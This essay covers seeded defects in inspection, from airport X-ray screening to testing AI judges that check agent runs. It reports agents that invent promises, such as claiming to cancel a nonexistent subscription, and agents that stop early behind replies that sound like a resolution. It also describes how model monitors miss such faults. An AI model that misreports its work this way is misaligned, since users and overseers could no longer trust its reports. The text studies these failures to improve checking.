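Airports routinely use seeded defects. A threat image projection system inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Many countries require such systems, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Airports also use them to find screeners who miss too many threats. Becker and colleagues note that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.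 Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

Seeded defects may also help people find real ones by making targets seem more common. Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, of which 2% contained a target. Among these they inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback after each image in a burst. People then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made people more willing to report a target. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of cytologists looking for cervical cancer, found that bursts improved d′ as well. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

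*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether seeding could replace a second reader. One person instead of two searched each image, then used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, people spent 22.8 seconds on images they judged empty, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. They caught more targets but probably raised more false alarms. Neither of the two experiments found convincing evidence of a higher d′, but each had only seven pairs of initial searchers and could have missed a moderate improvement.

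Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T raised the hit rate on the original 250, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattering the extra displays worked as well as grouping them in one block.

But the benefit depended on the seeded target resembling the real one. When people searched for both Ts and Os, they improved more on whichever letter the researchers seeded more often. So seeding a batch of citations only with invented papers might not help a person notice wrong authors.

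For an agent, the benefit of seeding defects depends on whether the items share a context. If each citation is checked in a separate call, seeding can measure the agent's accuracy but can't improve it. In a shared prompt or a long session, seeds change the mix of items in the context. Hida and colleagues' results on abstract screening suggest that this could raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model.

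### Why a seeded defect needs a clean twin

Mohammadi shows that the usual measure in seeded-defect tests, the number of defects a checker catches, can be badly misleading. In his simulated support desk, a scripted agent handles refund requests without mistakes. A program copies some of these clean runs and inserts one fault into each copy, so every faulty run has a matching clean run. The tests used 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones.

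Four of the six fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might issue a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible, then send the same reply it would have sent after checking. A judge that reads only the customer's request and the final reply gets the same input for the faulty run and its twin, so it can't detect the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type.

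It did so because it also flagged many clean runs. The judge rejected 13 of 17 faultless full-price refunds, and it scored best on the two fault types that the program inserted only into refunds. When Mohammadi reran the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the hit rates on the four types fell by up to 54 percentage points, to between 20% and 26%, although the judge could never see any of these faults.

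The remedy is to judge each faulty run and its clean twin, then subtract the flag rate for the twins from the flag rate for the faulty runs. Mohammadi calls this difference paired discrimination. The table shows it for all six fault types combined, counting only the faulty runs whose twins the judges also saw.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
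| 14B model, reads only the request and reply | 61% | 33% | 16 points |
| 14B model, checks every step | 86% | 0% | 83 points |
| 14B model, checks every step, majority of three | 84% | 1% | 81 points |
| 8B model, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −1 point |
| Coded rules | 67% | 0% | 60 points |

The 8B model (8 billion parameters) has the highest hit rate but is useless because it flags almost everything. An ordinary false alarm rate would show that, but it isn't always enough. For the judge that reads only the reply, subtracting the overall false alarm rate from the overall hit rate gives 28 points, while pairing gives 16. The results differ mainly because many faults were in the kinds of case this judge tended to flag anyway.

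An editor can make a twin of a sound citation by copying it and changing one author's name. If the agent flags 80% of the altered citations and 50% of the originals, the alteration accounts for only 30 of the 80 percentage points. An agent that saw both versions together could find the error by comparing them, so they should go into separate calls, or into the same position in two otherwise identical batches. Repeating the test at positions 10 and 190 would show whether the agent gets worse at telling the two versions apart later in a batch.

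Results on seeded defects may not apply to real ones. Mohammadi also had the 14B model play the support agent in 60 new cases, and the coded rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of them, compared with 44 of 50 seeded faults of the same type. The 7 it missed all ended in a reply that sounded like a resolution, which the seeded versions never did. The sample is small, and the judge was the same model that had made the mistakes, which may have made them harder for it to recognise.

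### Feedback and checklists

Faster feedback halved the percentage of faults that the glassworks inspectors missed, but part of the benefit of seeded targets doesn't seem to come from feedback. Becker and colleagues tested feedback and seeded targets separately and concluded that seeding helps mainly by making targets seem more common.

Feedback can affect a model's later verdicts only if someone adds it to the context or uses it to rewrite the instructions. Adding it to a long session may not be enough. In 34 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent responded to a sign of trouble, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and typically the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. An editor who finds a repeated mistake is probably better off correcting the instructions and rechecking the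 affected citations in fresh contexts.

A checklist is meant to prevent misses by making the checker look everywhere, but this is hard to achieve with people. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, presenting half of the items at a time, and making people wait before they answered. Asking people which item looked most like the target did work. But that produces a candidate in every image, and when people then had to decide whether the candidate was a real target, the low-prevalence effect returned.

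Models seem to respond better to such instructions. Mohammadi gave the 14B model the full record of every run and varied the instruction. On faults that left the final reply unchanged, the model's paired discrimination was 69 points when he asked it to judge the reply and 100 when he told it to check each step. The instruction to check each step mattered most for faults that didn't affect the outcome. For example, when the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, the model caught 6 of 50 cases without the instruction and all 50 with it.

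The same instruction did little to help the model catch invented promises in the agent's replies. The model caught one, about a voucher, all eight times, but the other three only once in 42 cases. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The model went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. A checklist for citations should therefore name each kind of defect, such as wrong authors or a paper that doesn't support the claim, instead of just telling the agent to be thorough.

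The prompt's wording also needs testing on the model that will use it. Peng and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told models to pass a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely. On coding trajectories, this prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

### Replacing judgement with measurement

Aircraft inspectors who see a suspicious mark can request an eddy-current test instead of deciding by eye. Similarly, an agent can use a program to check a fact directly. The program applies the same rule to the 200th item as to the first, and earlier items don't affect the result unless someone designs it that way.

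Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, compared their coded verifiers with a model judge on tasks in desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet. The verifiers read the state of the application directly, while the model judge examined the agent's actions and screenshots. People judged the same 120 runs. The coded verifiers agreed with them on 113 runs, and the model judge on 95.

The gap was smaller for individual requirements, where the coded verifiers agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%. The benchmark's tasks average about seven requirements, so small differences in accuracy per item add up, as they do in any batch scored as a whole. Many of the model's mistakes involved details that are hard to see in a screenshot, such as two words typed into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The coded verifiers could read the application data, so they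 had better evidence as well as a different method. A model with access to the same data might do better.

The programs also needed checking. An AI agent had written them, and at first they agreed with people on only 85.2% of the tasks. Wei and colleagues ran them on 450 simpler tasks and compared their results with a model's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of these. After automatic repairs fixed 68 of the 76, agreement with people rose to 94.1%. A model judge can therefore help test a program even if the judge is less accurate than the finished program.

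Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of the comparison because a program couldn't reliably verify some of their requirements, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right boxes.

Mohammadi's coded rules have the same limit. They caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types, because no rule covered them. He later added a rule that the agent must use its tools in a fixed order. This rule caught all 50 faults of one missed type, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 model-driven agent runs that had passed the original checks, because an agent can do the job properly in a different order.

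A program can check a bibliography by looking up each identifier and comparing the title, authors and year with a database record. It would need to tolerate some abbreviations and missing accents, or it would flag many sound citations. An agent or a person would still have to judge whether each paper supports the sentence that cites it, but could skip the citations that the program had already found defective.
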